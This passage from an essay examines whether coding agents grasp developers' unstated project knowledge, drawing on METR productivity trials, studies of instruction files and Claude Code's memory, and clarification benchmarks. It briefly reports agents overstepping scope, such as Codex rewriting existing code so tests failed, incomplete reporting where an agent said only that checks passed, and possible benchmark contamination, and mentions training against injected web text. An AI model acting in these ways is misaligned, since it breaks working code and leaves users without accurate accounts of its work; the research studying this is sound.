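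Unreliability probably explains a good deal too. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions in Cursor, and in recorded sessions they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up AI output. Some of that cleanup involved the project's conventions, which a newcomer might also get wrong. But one developer described a tool that started editing random other parts of a file, which even a programmer new to the project would know not to do.

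The trial itself seems less likely to explain the slowdown. Some developers said that taking part had led them to overuse AI, but the results for those who used it normally were not clearly different. With AI, developers wrote 47% more code for each hour they had expected a task to take, which might mean that they did more than the task required. But that difference could be due to chance, and AI slowed developers less if they said they had expanded their tasks. Screen recordings gave almost the same result as the self-reported times. One developer with more than 50 hours of experience in Cursor worked faster with AI, but one person's result can't show that practice was the reason.

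Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any single piece of this evidence, because the trial was too small for reliable comparisons between subgroups. But two of the explanations lead to different predictions. If the main problem was unreliable tools, better models should remove the slowdown even if nobody writes down what the developers know, but if the main problem was that unwritten knowledge, the slowdown should persist.

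### Whether the slowdown has gone

The slowdown has almost certainly gone. The evidence is messy because developers have become so reluctant to work without AI that it is hard to make a fair comparison.

In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones contributed more than 800 tasks.

| | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
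| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of them, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so these figures alone don't rule out a small slowdown. But the trial probably missed the people and tasks that gain most from AI. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI, although a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but AI only two. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

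METR therefore considers the estimates a likely lower bound on the speedup, but calls its data very weak evidence of the speedup's size.

The ten returning developers are the most informative group. They presumably still knew a lot about their projects that nobody had written down, yet the estimate for them moved from a slowdown to a speedup. Better tools may have recovered some of that knowledge by searching the code more thoroughly. Even so, if the estimates are roughly right, the AI's lack of unwritten knowledge isn't enough by itself to slow experts down. The new developers came from a more varied set of projects, including smaller and younger ones, where there should be less unwritten history and AI should help more. Their estimated speedup was smaller, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference is weak evidence.

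Later measurements are consistent with the 2025 trial, but none of them repeats its comparison. In a survey from May 2026, METR (2026) asked technical workers how much faster AI made them, and the median answer was a factor of three. The 2025 trial gives some reason to doubt that answer. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had raised the value of their work, possibly because they had the trial in mind.

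METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot with much newer models. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. So the tools are still improving quickly, but nobody in the pilot worked without AI. An agent can also time a script without working out what a colleague would want.

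METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is closer to ordinary work because it concerns people who develop their own company's systems. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), its main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and it tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative. Still, it would be surprising if tools that still slowed experts down had produced such an acceleration.

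### Contractors and maintainers on the same issues

Agents may speed up developers by doing more of the work that doesn't depend on what maintainers know, so a speedup doesn't show that agents now have that knowledge. Giving the same task to two people, only one of whom knows the project, can help show how much this knowledge helps.

METR ran a small trial for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), timing both maintainers and outside contractors as they worked on real issues from one of its own software projects. Maintainers then scored the results as they would in a review. A score of 1 meant they could accept the change as it was, 0.75 that they could accept it despite small flaws, and 0.25 that it needed minor changes first.

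| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fix a plotting step that failed with a missing-file error | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 |
| Change how a statistical method weights its data | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 |
| One half of a two-part issue | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1 |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 |

The contractors took between 5 and 19 times as long. The second task shows one reason. Its description was only a short title and one sentence about how the "hierarchical bootstrapping does not reweight runs". (Bootstrapping estimates uncertainty by drawing repeated samples from the data.) A maintainer could tell from this description what to change and how. The contractor spent almost two hours on the task and still produced something the project couldn't accept.

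Four tasks from one project can't give a reliable ratio, and the maintainers may also have been better programmers, but a fivefold gap between people is too large to ignore. An agent may therefore do worse than a maintainer because it is new to the project, and its result needn't mean that it has the wrong kind of mind. Naur's group B was in the same position because it lacked the program theory that group A had.

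METR tried GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on these issues, and they also performed more like newcomers. The time a contractor needed predicted the models' success better than the time a maintainer needed. None of them managed to add the comments to the ten files in about 30 attempts, although a maintainer could do it in five minutes.

The contractors and the models struggled for different reasons. The contractors often didn't know the project's tools and had to look them up, or remind themselves what bootstrapping was. The models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the codebase. So the contractors' times can't show how fast a model would be if it had the missing context. The models are also very old now, and their trouble with ten files may have had more to do with keeping track of a longer task than with the project's unwritten rules.

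Knowing the project also affected how people judged the work. When different maintainers scored the same changes, their scores correlated at 88% to 91%, while the contractors' scores correlated at only 50% to 60%. The maintainers apparently shared a standard that the contractors hadn't picked up. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, new junior engineers often need weeks before they contribute much. They presumably learn some of this standard in that time.

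### Why maintainers reject code that passes its tests

If agents write code faster but the code doesn't meet the project's standards, reviewers will have more to do. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found signs of this in data from 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding agents raised productivity in writing code, but reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

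METR's maintainer study helps explain what reviewers object to. About half of the agents' changes that passed the tests did not meet the maintainers' standards. The changes came from five models and addressed 95 issues in three Python projects.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. For the question of whether agents understand people, it helps to sort those reasons differently from the study:

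| Kind of problem | Category in the study | What it would be in the payment client |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unstated standards | Code quality | A new retry loop, when the project already has a standard one |
| Poor quality | Code quality | The same ten lines copied into three functions |
| Wrong behaviour | Core functionality, or breaks other code | A second charge, or refunds that stop working |

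Copied code is bad in almost any project, and an agent can avoid it without knowing anything about its colleagues. To avoid adding a retry loop that doesn't fit the project, it has to find out how the project does things and realise that the reviewer will care. METR counted both as code quality, so its figures don't show how many rejections were due to unstated standards. Wrong behaviour is also hard to classify. Some of it is ordinary error, but an agent whose code charges customers twice may have written exactly what it intended and misjudged what the requester took for granted.

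Reviewers accepted changes from Claude Opus 4 hardly more often than those from the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many changes that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models. All of these models had the same opportunity to read each project and none had worked on it before, so the differences must come from the models themselves. This suggests that training can teach at least some of what reviewers want.

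The agents had only one attempt, but METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests. METR expects better prompting to fix many of the problems. But the submitted changes were much less useful than their test results implied. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the hidden tests half the time on tasks that would take a person about 50 minutes, but it satisfied the maintainers half the time only on tasks of about eight minutes. Both figures are rough because the tasks don't vary enough in length for a precise estimate.

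Current models would surely do better, but they haven't closed this kind of gap everywhere. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the organization's standard for its employees. Because Epoch AI is a research group, this result is weaker evidence about software than the maintainers' reviews are.

### What a knowledgeable user still adds

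The maintainers judged finished changes, but in ordinary use a person can steer the agent while it works. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines how much that person's knowledge matters, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

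A model read each session and rated the user's expertise at that task, from novice to expert, so someone who has never written Python can count as an expert. In Anthropic's example, an accountant asks for a Python script, states exactly which rules it must enforce when reconciling the accounts, and notices that it mishandles an unusual case at the end of the month.

Sessions with novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Verified success means the model rated the user's goal as achieved and found hard evidence, such as passing tests or committed code. In sessions that ran into trouble, novices still reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

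Knowing how to program mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. So a user mostly contributes an understanding of the problem, which lets her say what she wants and recognise when the agent hasn't produced it. The payment client's author has that advantage too, since she can tell the agent about the bank in one sentence.

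The gap between novices and the rest may be smaller than it looks. Beginners probably run tests and commit their code less often, so their successful sessions would leave less hard evidence. On a looser measure that includes partial success, novices reached 77% and more knowledgeable users about 91%. The expertise ratings also overlap with success, because the model rated a user as more expert if she gave precise instructions and corrected Claude, which both help a session succeed. Anthropic compared sessions of similar type and value, which removes some other differences between users but not this overlap.

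There is also no comparison with human programmers, who would also do worse for a client who can't describe the problem, though a good one would ask questions until the client's needs became clear. If agents learned to do this well, novices should catch up with more knowledgeable users. Anthropic proposes to watch for a similar change, and says a shrinking advantage for experts would suggest models had begun to supply the judgement that users now bring.

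## Instruction files and stored notes for coding agents

The payment client's author can tell an agent about the bank in one sentence, but the next session starts without it. She can put the sentence in the project's instruction file, or the agent can save a note of its own. Either way, the model in a later session will have to rely on a line of text, because it didn't see the conversation.

### What developers write and when the agent reads it

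Anthropic advises developers to add a line to CLAUDE.md when Claude makes the same mistake twice, when a reviewer catches something Claude should have known, or when a new teammate would need the same information. *Agent READMEs* (2025) surveyed about 2,300 instruction files. According to *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026), 70% of these files included implementation details, 68% described the architecture, and 62% gave commands to build and run the program, but under 15% covered security. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) adds restrictions on changing code to the common contents. None of these categories is about people, though some of the rules presumably began as reviewers' objections.

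Claude Code loads the CLAUDE.md from the directory where it starts and from every directory above it. It loads a subdirectory's CLAUDE.md only when it works on something there. By default it reads AGENTS.md, the format Codex uses, only if it finds no CLAUDE.md.

*System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces the rules that Codex follows. An AGENTS.md file deeper in the directory tree overrides one higher up, and a direct request from the user overrides both. If the shop's file forbids retrying bank transfers and the colleague asks for retries on every payment, his request overrides the file, but a competent programmer would first wonder whether he knew about the ban.

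Instruction files share the context window with the code, the conversation and the output of commands. Anthropic recommends keeping them under 200 lines because longer files use more context and make Claude less likely to follow them. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that nobody had tested the usual advice about length and placement by varying one feature at a time.

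Instruction files rarely take up much of a model's context window. The developer-written files studied in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) averaged 641 words, less than a thousandth of a million-token window, and their length had no significant effect on the results. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) stated 16 rules once and then gave an agent up to 96 unrelated tasks. The agent followed every rule in all seven trials, although the text had grown to about 140,000 tokens. So agents seem to keep following a rule for a long time if it remains in the window.

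### Claude Code's three tiers of memory

Claude Code also takes notes without being asked. If the payment client's author rejects a change and explains that one bank blocks a card after the third attempt, Claude has to decide whether this will be useful in a later session. It is meant to save the user's role and preferences, corrections, decisions that the code and its history don't show, and where to find outside information. It skips anything it could work out from the code.

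If Claude decides to keep the remark, it writes a topic file and adds a line to an index called MEMORY.md. The result might look like this:

```
MEMORY.md                    (index, loaded in every session)
- Card retries: limit is 2, see feedback_card_retries.md

feedback_card_retries.md     (topic file, opened when needed)
One bank blocks a card after a third failed attempt.
Don't raise MAX_ATTEMPTS to reduce failed checkouts.
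```

The next session loads the index but not the topic file. When somebody asks for fewer failed checkouts, Claude has to recognize that the index line about card retries is relevant and open the file. If the index outgrows its limit, Claude Code prompts Claude to shorten it, because the next session won't load anything past the limit.

The third tier consists of transcripts of earlier sessions. The Batch's *Claude Code’s Source Leaks, OpenAI Exits Video Generation, Gemini Adds Music Generation* describes source code that Anthropic published by accident in March 2026. It reports that Claude can search the transcripts for relevant lines but doesn't load them into its context. Claude Code eventually deletes old transcripts, while notes stay until Claude or the user removes them. Claude may therefore lose the remark about the bank for good if it failed to recognise that the remark was important.

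The notes also stay on one machine. A team shares its CLAUDE.md, but if Sam's agent learns about the bank, Dana's agent doesn't.

The Batch describes three stages of compaction, in which Claude Code first cuts old tool output, then summarises the recent session, and finally compresses the whole conversation. Anthropic says Claude Code then reloads the main CLAUDE.md and the memory index from disk. It also rereads the session's most recently modified files, up to five, but gives only the location of any file longer than 5,000 tokens. Rules that apply to a single directory are summarised with the rest of the conversation and reloaded only when Claude works in that directory again.

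A sentence in the main CLAUDE.md will therefore survive compaction, while a more important sentence from the conversation will survive only if the summary includes it. A design note that Claude read but didn't edit is likely to be displaced by five files that Claude has just changed. Users can tell Claude Code what to focus on when it compacts, but they have to know what the next task will need.

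### Tests of instruction files

Gloaguen and colleagues ran the first large controlled test of whether instruction files help coding agents. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, two OpenAI models (GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5.1 mini) in Codex, and a small open model in Qwen Code. The agents worked on 300 SWE-bench tasks and on 138 new tasks from 12 less familiar Python projects whose developers had written instruction files. Each agent tried every task without an instruction file and with a model-generated one. It also tried the new tasks with the developers' file.

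| Instruction file | Change in success rate | p-value | Change in cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written by a model, SWE-bench tasks | −0.5% | 0.87 | +20% |
| Written by a model, new tasks | −2% | 0.37 | +23% |
| Written by developers, new tasks | +2.4% | 0.21 | up to +19% |

(The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the file had no effect.)

Chance could easily explain all three changes in success, but the developers' files did significantly better than the models' files (p = 0.038). Most of the models' files contained an overview of the project, but the agents took no fewer steps to reach the relevant code when they had one.

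The agents did follow instructions. When the file mentioned the Python tool `uv`, they used it 1.6 times per task, and otherwise they almost never used it. They also ran more tests and read more code, which explains the extra cost.

For the new tasks, however, Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite vague issues as detailed specifications so that the hidden tests would be fair. An agent with a complete specification has little need to know what the requester left out, and the hidden tests don't measure whether its code would satisfy a reviewer. The results are good evidence against using these files to describe the codebase, but they are much less informative about using the files to record what people want.

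*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) later reported a similar comparison with newer models on 17 tasks from three projects. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex passed 58.8% without one and 56.9% with one. A study this small would miss even a 30-point effect nearly half the time.

Khatri also examined four near misses and concluded that the agents had lacked skill rather than knowledge of the project. That conclusion is debatable in at least one case, where the task called for code that refreshes a login token before it expires and the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri calls this a design choice, but a line stating how the project handles tokens might have settled that choice.

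In one project, the instruction file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and took about a quarter less time. This comparison covers only five tasks, but it shows how a file can save time without changing whether the code passes.

Instruction files make a much bigger difference when studies measure whether agents follow a convention. Mohammadi and colleagues built projects whose code demonstrated good practices, such as storing money as whole cents. Agents followed these practices in 33% of decisions when given only the code, and every time when also given a written standard that agreed with it.

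Compliance looks less reliable in ordinary development. Voria and colleagues used scripts to check 2,053 instructions against changes that agents had made in real projects. The agents followed 54.4% of the instructions every time and 37.3% never. These figures are rough, because half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant changes and about three in ten of the scripts were wrong. Some scripts were too strict because they treated an example in the file as the rule. But among instructions with at least five relevant changes, the agents still followed most either every time or never.

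### What a written rule leaves out

The online shop's instruction file might contain these lines:

```
- Run `make test-payments` before committing.
- Put the unit in the name of any time value, e.g. timeout_ms.
- Do not edit anything in vendor/.
- Never retry a bank transfer.
- Keep MAX_ATTEMPTS at 2.
```

The test command, the naming rule and the forbidden directory can be written down with almost nothing lost. An agent can follow them without knowing why they exist, and a reviewer can check whether it did. The shop can also keep the agent out of `vendor/` with software that works regardless of what Claude decides, as Anthropic recommends for forbidden actions.

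The ban on retrying transfers, by contrast, exists because the provider can't recognise a repeated transfer, and the shop should remove it if it moves to a provider that can. An agent couldn't learn this from the line. It also can't tell whether two attempts is a hard limit or a cautious first guess.

Developers can write the reason for a rule next to it. *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025) recommends this because later readers can then evaluate the reason when requirements change. Anthropic's tool for trimming CLAUDE.md files also keeps reasons and known pitfalls, while removing what Claude can find in the code. If the shop's file mentioned repeated transfers, an agent could check the new provider's documentation and suggest dropping the ban. But someone has to think the reason is worth recording, and the programmer who set the limit of two attempts thought the matter was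 settled.

Even the person who wrote a rule may not have considered when to break it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested agents on small projects with an instruction file that told them to add idempotency keys, which are identifiers like the `request_id` in the payment client, and to do exactly what the task asked. Dhuri hadn't noticed that these two rules could conflict. Three of the four agents followed the task, and their scores on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex followed the rule about keys, and its score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%.

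In Dhuri's tests, the task took priority, but Codex's reading wasn't absurd, because these keys exist to prevent double charges. An agent would have had to guess which rule Dhuri cared about more. The worst failures came from only four projects, so they don't show how often Codex would make this choice.

### Notes that pass from one model to the next

Claude Code's notes are plain text, so a new model can read what an older one wrote. Notes could therefore arguably provide continual learning without any change to the weights. After each task, the model would write a few short notes that stay in every prompt, along with longer documents to look up when needed. If half of a million-token window were free for the short notes, and ten tasks a day each added 1,000 tokens, the space would last 50 days. A newer model could then condense the notes and continue from there, combining its greater general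 ability with what earlier models had learned about the particular job.

Writing such notes well takes theory of mind, because the model has to predict what information a reader without its current context will lack and how that reader will interpret a short line. "Keep MAX_ATTEMPTS at 2" is clear to a model that has just been told about the bank, but a later session may treat it as an arbitrary setting. Models will probably get better at this, particularly if companies reward them during training when a new session performs well with their notes.

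Outdated notes are a more serious problem, because agents rely on them too much. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 projects in which the instruction file prescribed one convention and all the existing code used another. Claude Code and Codex followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those. In the experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues, agents with an outdated standard never chose the better form, so they did worse than agents with no standard.

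Xu and Wu attribute this to how agents receive the two sources. The file arrives as an instruction and the code as tool output, and developers train models to give tool output lower priority so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of them. Outdated files are probably common. Xu and Wu cite a finding that 73.8% of such files in 441 company projects never changed after they were added.

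Adding one sentence that told the agent to follow the existing code over conflicting documentation raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. This is a useful fix, but the file was the outdated source in all 40 projects. If the shop had just recorded a decision to store money as whole cents but hadn't yet changed any code, an agent following that instruction would keep using the old format. A competent programmer would check whether the file or the code was newer, or ask.

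A note can also be up to date and still not apply to the task. Dhuri thought this was true of the rule about idempotency keys. Claude Code lets developers reduce this risk by loading some rules only when the agent works with matching files. But if the ban on retrying transfers loads only with the payment client's files, an agent working on subscriptions elsewhere in the project may never see it.

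Somebody therefore has to choose what the model sees. *In-context learning presupposes context engineering* makes this point against Amodei, arguing that his proposal moves the learning out of the weights and into the files and software that fill the context window. The argument for inherited notes can still hold, but people or models have to keep selecting and correcting the notes. Claude already does part of this work, and The Batch reports that the leaked code included an unreleased feature for merging duplicate notes and removing contradictions. A model can find two notes that contradict each other, or one that mentions a deleted file. But if a reviewer changes her mind and doesn't write it down, the agent can find out only from her.

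## Unclear instructions and the decision to ask

The extras that suit ezyang's command-line calculator depend on whether it will be released, but also on whether it deals with outside systems and how it will be used. The instruction "implement a CLI calculator" includes none of these details. Crash reports matter if the program deals with outside systems, because its developers may be unable to reproduce a failure. Usage tracking could suit a company tool whose users have agreed to it, but it would be badly out of place in an open-source calculator that runs only on its owner's computer.

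Such a request is an underspecified instruction, which leaves out information needed to do what the person wants. An agent can infer the missing part from the evidence it has, look it up, ask, or guess. A competent programmer does all four with the payment request. She infers that nobody should be charged twice, looks up whether the provider recognises repeats, asks what to do about bank transfers, and guesses that customers will wait ten seconds.

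### When a question is worth the interruption

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, propose that an agent should weigh what it expects to gain from an answer against the burden on the user. A simple version of the rule is:

```
ask if  (p − r) × L > q

p = chance that the agent's guess is wrong
r = chance that it is still wrong after hearing the answer
L = cost of a wrong guess
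q = cost of asking
```

Suppose a question costs the colleague at the online shop ten minutes, including the time he needs to get back into his own work, and his answer always settles the matter, so r is zero. With invented but plausible figures, the payment request gives:

| What the agent doesn't know | Chance of a wrong guess | Cost of a wrong guess | Expected cost of guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
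| How long a customer may wait | 40% | 5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Whether the project has a standard way of retrying | 50% | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| Whether to risk double charges on bank transfers | 30% | 20 hours | 6 hours |

The agent should guess the waiting time and mention its guess, and it should ask about the transfers. Asking about the standard way of retrying would also be justified, but searching the project wouldn't take ten minutes of anyone's time, so the agent should search first.

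A wrong waiting time does little harm here only because the colleague can change one number when he reads the agent's message. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes ease of correction in its calculation, so its assistant acts at once if it is fairly certain or if the user can easily correct it. Asking also interrupts the user, and *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites older research in which the effect of an interruption on people's work depended on when it came.

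The first few questions seem to bring most of the benefit. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang (2026) limited eight models to between one and three questions in customer-service tasks. The limit reduced the burden on users by 36% to 73%, and the models kept 86% to 94% of the reward they earned with unlimited questions.

A weakness of the rule is that the agent has to estimate p itself. If it puts the chance of being wrong about bank transfers at half a percent, it expects to lose six minutes by guessing, so it won't ask. An agent that never notices the question about transfers won't do the calculation at all.

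### Ambig-SWE

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents notice when instructions are unclear. The study used GPT-4o to shorten each of the 500 screened issues in SWE-bench Verified. The short versions kept the technical terms but lost much of the detail, especially code snippets and error messages.

They then compared three conditions. In the Full condition, the agent got the original issue and could not ask questions. In the Hidden condition, it got the short version and again could not ask questions. In the Interaction condition, it got the short version and had to ask questions of a user simulator, a language model playing the user. The simulator answered only from the original issue and a list of the files that needed changing.

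Asking questions raised every model's score, by up to 74% over the Hidden condition. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its Full score, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached about 80%, and two older open models, Deepseek-v2 and Llama 3.1 70B, reached 59% and 54%. So the better models could find out most of what they needed when they had to ask.

The models also differed in how they asked questions. The Sonnet models searched the code first, then asked the user roughly four questions, mostly about how the program should behave. Qwen 3 Coder asked six but learned hardly any more. Deepseek-v2 asked about implementation details that someone reporting a bug often wouldn't know, which suggests that it modeled the user poorly.

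In a second experiment, the agent got either the original issue or the short one and could decide whether to ask. The correct choice was to ask only about the short ones. The table shows how often each model chose correctly under three prompts, where random guessing would score 50%.

| | "You may ask if anything is unclear" | "Check that you have everything you need" | "Asking is critical to success" |
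| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 84% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 57% | 63% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69% | 57% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% |

(The prompts are paraphrased.)

With the mildest prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask for clarification on 44% of the vague issues, and Sonnet 3.5 on 81%. Llama 3.1 asked often under the firmer prompts, but as often about clear issues as about vague ones, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked.

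Qwen's tendency not to ask questions may be more reasonable than it seems. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that the model filled gaps in the short issues from its own knowledge, sometimes correctly. If it had also seen some of these tasks in training, as the models that OpenAI checked had, it had little need to ask about bugs whose fixes it remembered.

The short issues were also vaguer than most vague issues people write, which tend to include an error message or a file name along with unfinished sentences. That should have made the gaps easier to notice. But the experiment counted only questions in the agent's first three turns, so it missed any agent that read the code for a while before asking.

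### HiL-Bench

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) test for that later moment in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They took 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks that leading models could usually solve, and removed or muddled three to five pieces of information in each. One database question is about "quick pit stops" in motor races but doesn't define "quick". One software task requires part of a version number to be handled "appropriately", which could mean at least three things. Other tasks contain two requirements that can't both be met.

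The agent can't find the missing facts anywhere in the project and is very unlikely to guess them, so it has to call a tool named `ask_human`. Another model answers the call. It returns the missing fact if the question is about one of the planted gaps, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". Most gaps become visible only after the agent starts work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database task but not the database, it asked about 11% of the gaps, down from 61%.

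An agent could find every gap by asking about everything, so Trinh and colleagues also score the questions:

```
precision = relevant questions / all questions
recall    = gaps resolved / all gaps
Ask-F1    = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

An agent that asks 50 questions, four of them relevant, and resolves four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

The next table gives the share of tasks that four models solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information and then when they had to ask for it.

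| | Software, told everything | Software, had to ask | Database, told everything | Database, had to ask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 86.0% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 86.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 88.7% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 90.7% | 39.3% |

These drops make the models look less skilled than they are, because missing a single gap fails the whole task. On the software tasks, the models resolved between 24% and 36% of the gaps. If a model notices each of four gaps 35% of the time, it finds all four in one attempt in 67, and succeeds at least once in three attempts only about 4% of the time.

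Models have since improved a lot. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led Scale Labs' ranking for *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. These figures appear to use the same three-attempt measure, over both kinds of task. Some of the rise may come from changes in how Scale ran the test, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored 24% in the spring and 38.3% in the December ranking. Newer models may also have trained on the tasks, two thirds of which are public. But the difference between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.2 in the same ranking, 38% against 77%, is hard to explain unless models have become better at noticing gaps.

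Allowing three attempts now overstates how well the models would serve a colleague who asks for retry logic, because that colleague gets only one attempt. A model that noticed each of four gaps 80% of the time would find all four in only 41% of single attempts, but would do so at least once in three attempts about 79% of the time.

Language models are still clearly better at writing code than at knowing when to ask. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, where the task descriptions are complete, Scale Labs reports scores of 99.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.2% for Gemini 4 Argon. On HiL-Bench, they score 57.0% and 62.0%. The benchmarks use different tasks, so the gap in scores is only a rough measure of this difference.

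HiL-Bench gives its agents a tool for asking questions of a well-informed person and instructs them to use it when they can't find the answer in the project. Many real requests come with no sign that someone is available to answer questions and no instruction to ask.

### Requirements that appear during the work

People often discover what they want when they see a result. Two benchmarks from 2026 reproduce this by having a simulated user respond to the agent's work.

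*Asuka-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 50 loose requests for web applications, such as a shopping site with a product list, a cart and user accounts. Each request had a detailed specification that the agent never saw, which covered details such as what should happen when somebody adds an out-of-stock item. After each version, another agent tried the site in a browser, and a user simulator described what had gone wrong.

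GPT-5.4 met 57% of the requirements in its first version, 82% in its second and 90% in its third, with harder requirements counting for more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored nearly the same. But after three rounds, GPT-5.4 had fully finished only 52% of the projects and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had finished 46%. The weakest combination of model and tooling finished 8%.

Six models also had one attempt with the full specification. They did 9 to 18 percentage points better than on their first attempt at the loose request, but all six did even better after three rounds of feedback. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met every requirement after eight rounds. So an agent can start with a poor understanding of what someone wants and still produce it, if that person keeps checking and explaining.

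These simulated users were unusually thorough, with about 16 sets of checks per project, and a website's faults are visible on the screen. But the colleague who asked for retries would try the checkout once, see it succeed, and approve it, then learn about the double charges from customers.

*PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) pairs existing coding tasks with different users, such as a shop owner who can't install software, an analyst who isn't allowed to change the database's indexes, or a student who wants to understand the fix. It turns each user's role and preferences into requirements that a program or a model can check. A first-time contributor, for example, may need the agent to keep its patch separate from changes that were already in the project, explain the fault, and report accurately which tests it ran. The user simulator brings up these requirements as the work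 proceeds.

An agent passes a task only if it meets all the added requirements and its code works. The test has 100 tasks and 186 such requirements. The next table shows each model's best result, with its HiL-Bench score for comparison.

| | PersonaCodeBench | HiL-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 48% | 65.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42% | 62.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 39% | not listed |
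| Grok 4.7 | 24% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 23% | 62.0% |

Grok 4.7 beats GPT-6 Astra at asking for missing facts but passes half as many tasks here, so the two tests probably measure different things.

Learning the requirements late explains little of the difficulty. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, passed 19% of the tasks, and 20% when the simulator listed all the requirements in its first message. It passed 45% when Wang, Hou and colleagues removed the simulator and the added requirements. They had looked for tasks that Luna could solve alone but not with the simulator, so the second comparison exaggerates the effect of removing them.

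Some of the failures do concern other people, though in a different way. One simulated manager wanted to know what users could now do and what they would see, but the agent reported that its checks had passed. It had the information he needed in its records but didn't put it in a form he could use.

### Instructions as evidence

A user can't answer a question about something he has never thought of. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a running example similar to the payment request. A checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. He doesn't know that most of the timed-out payments went through, but the agent can see this in the request logs.

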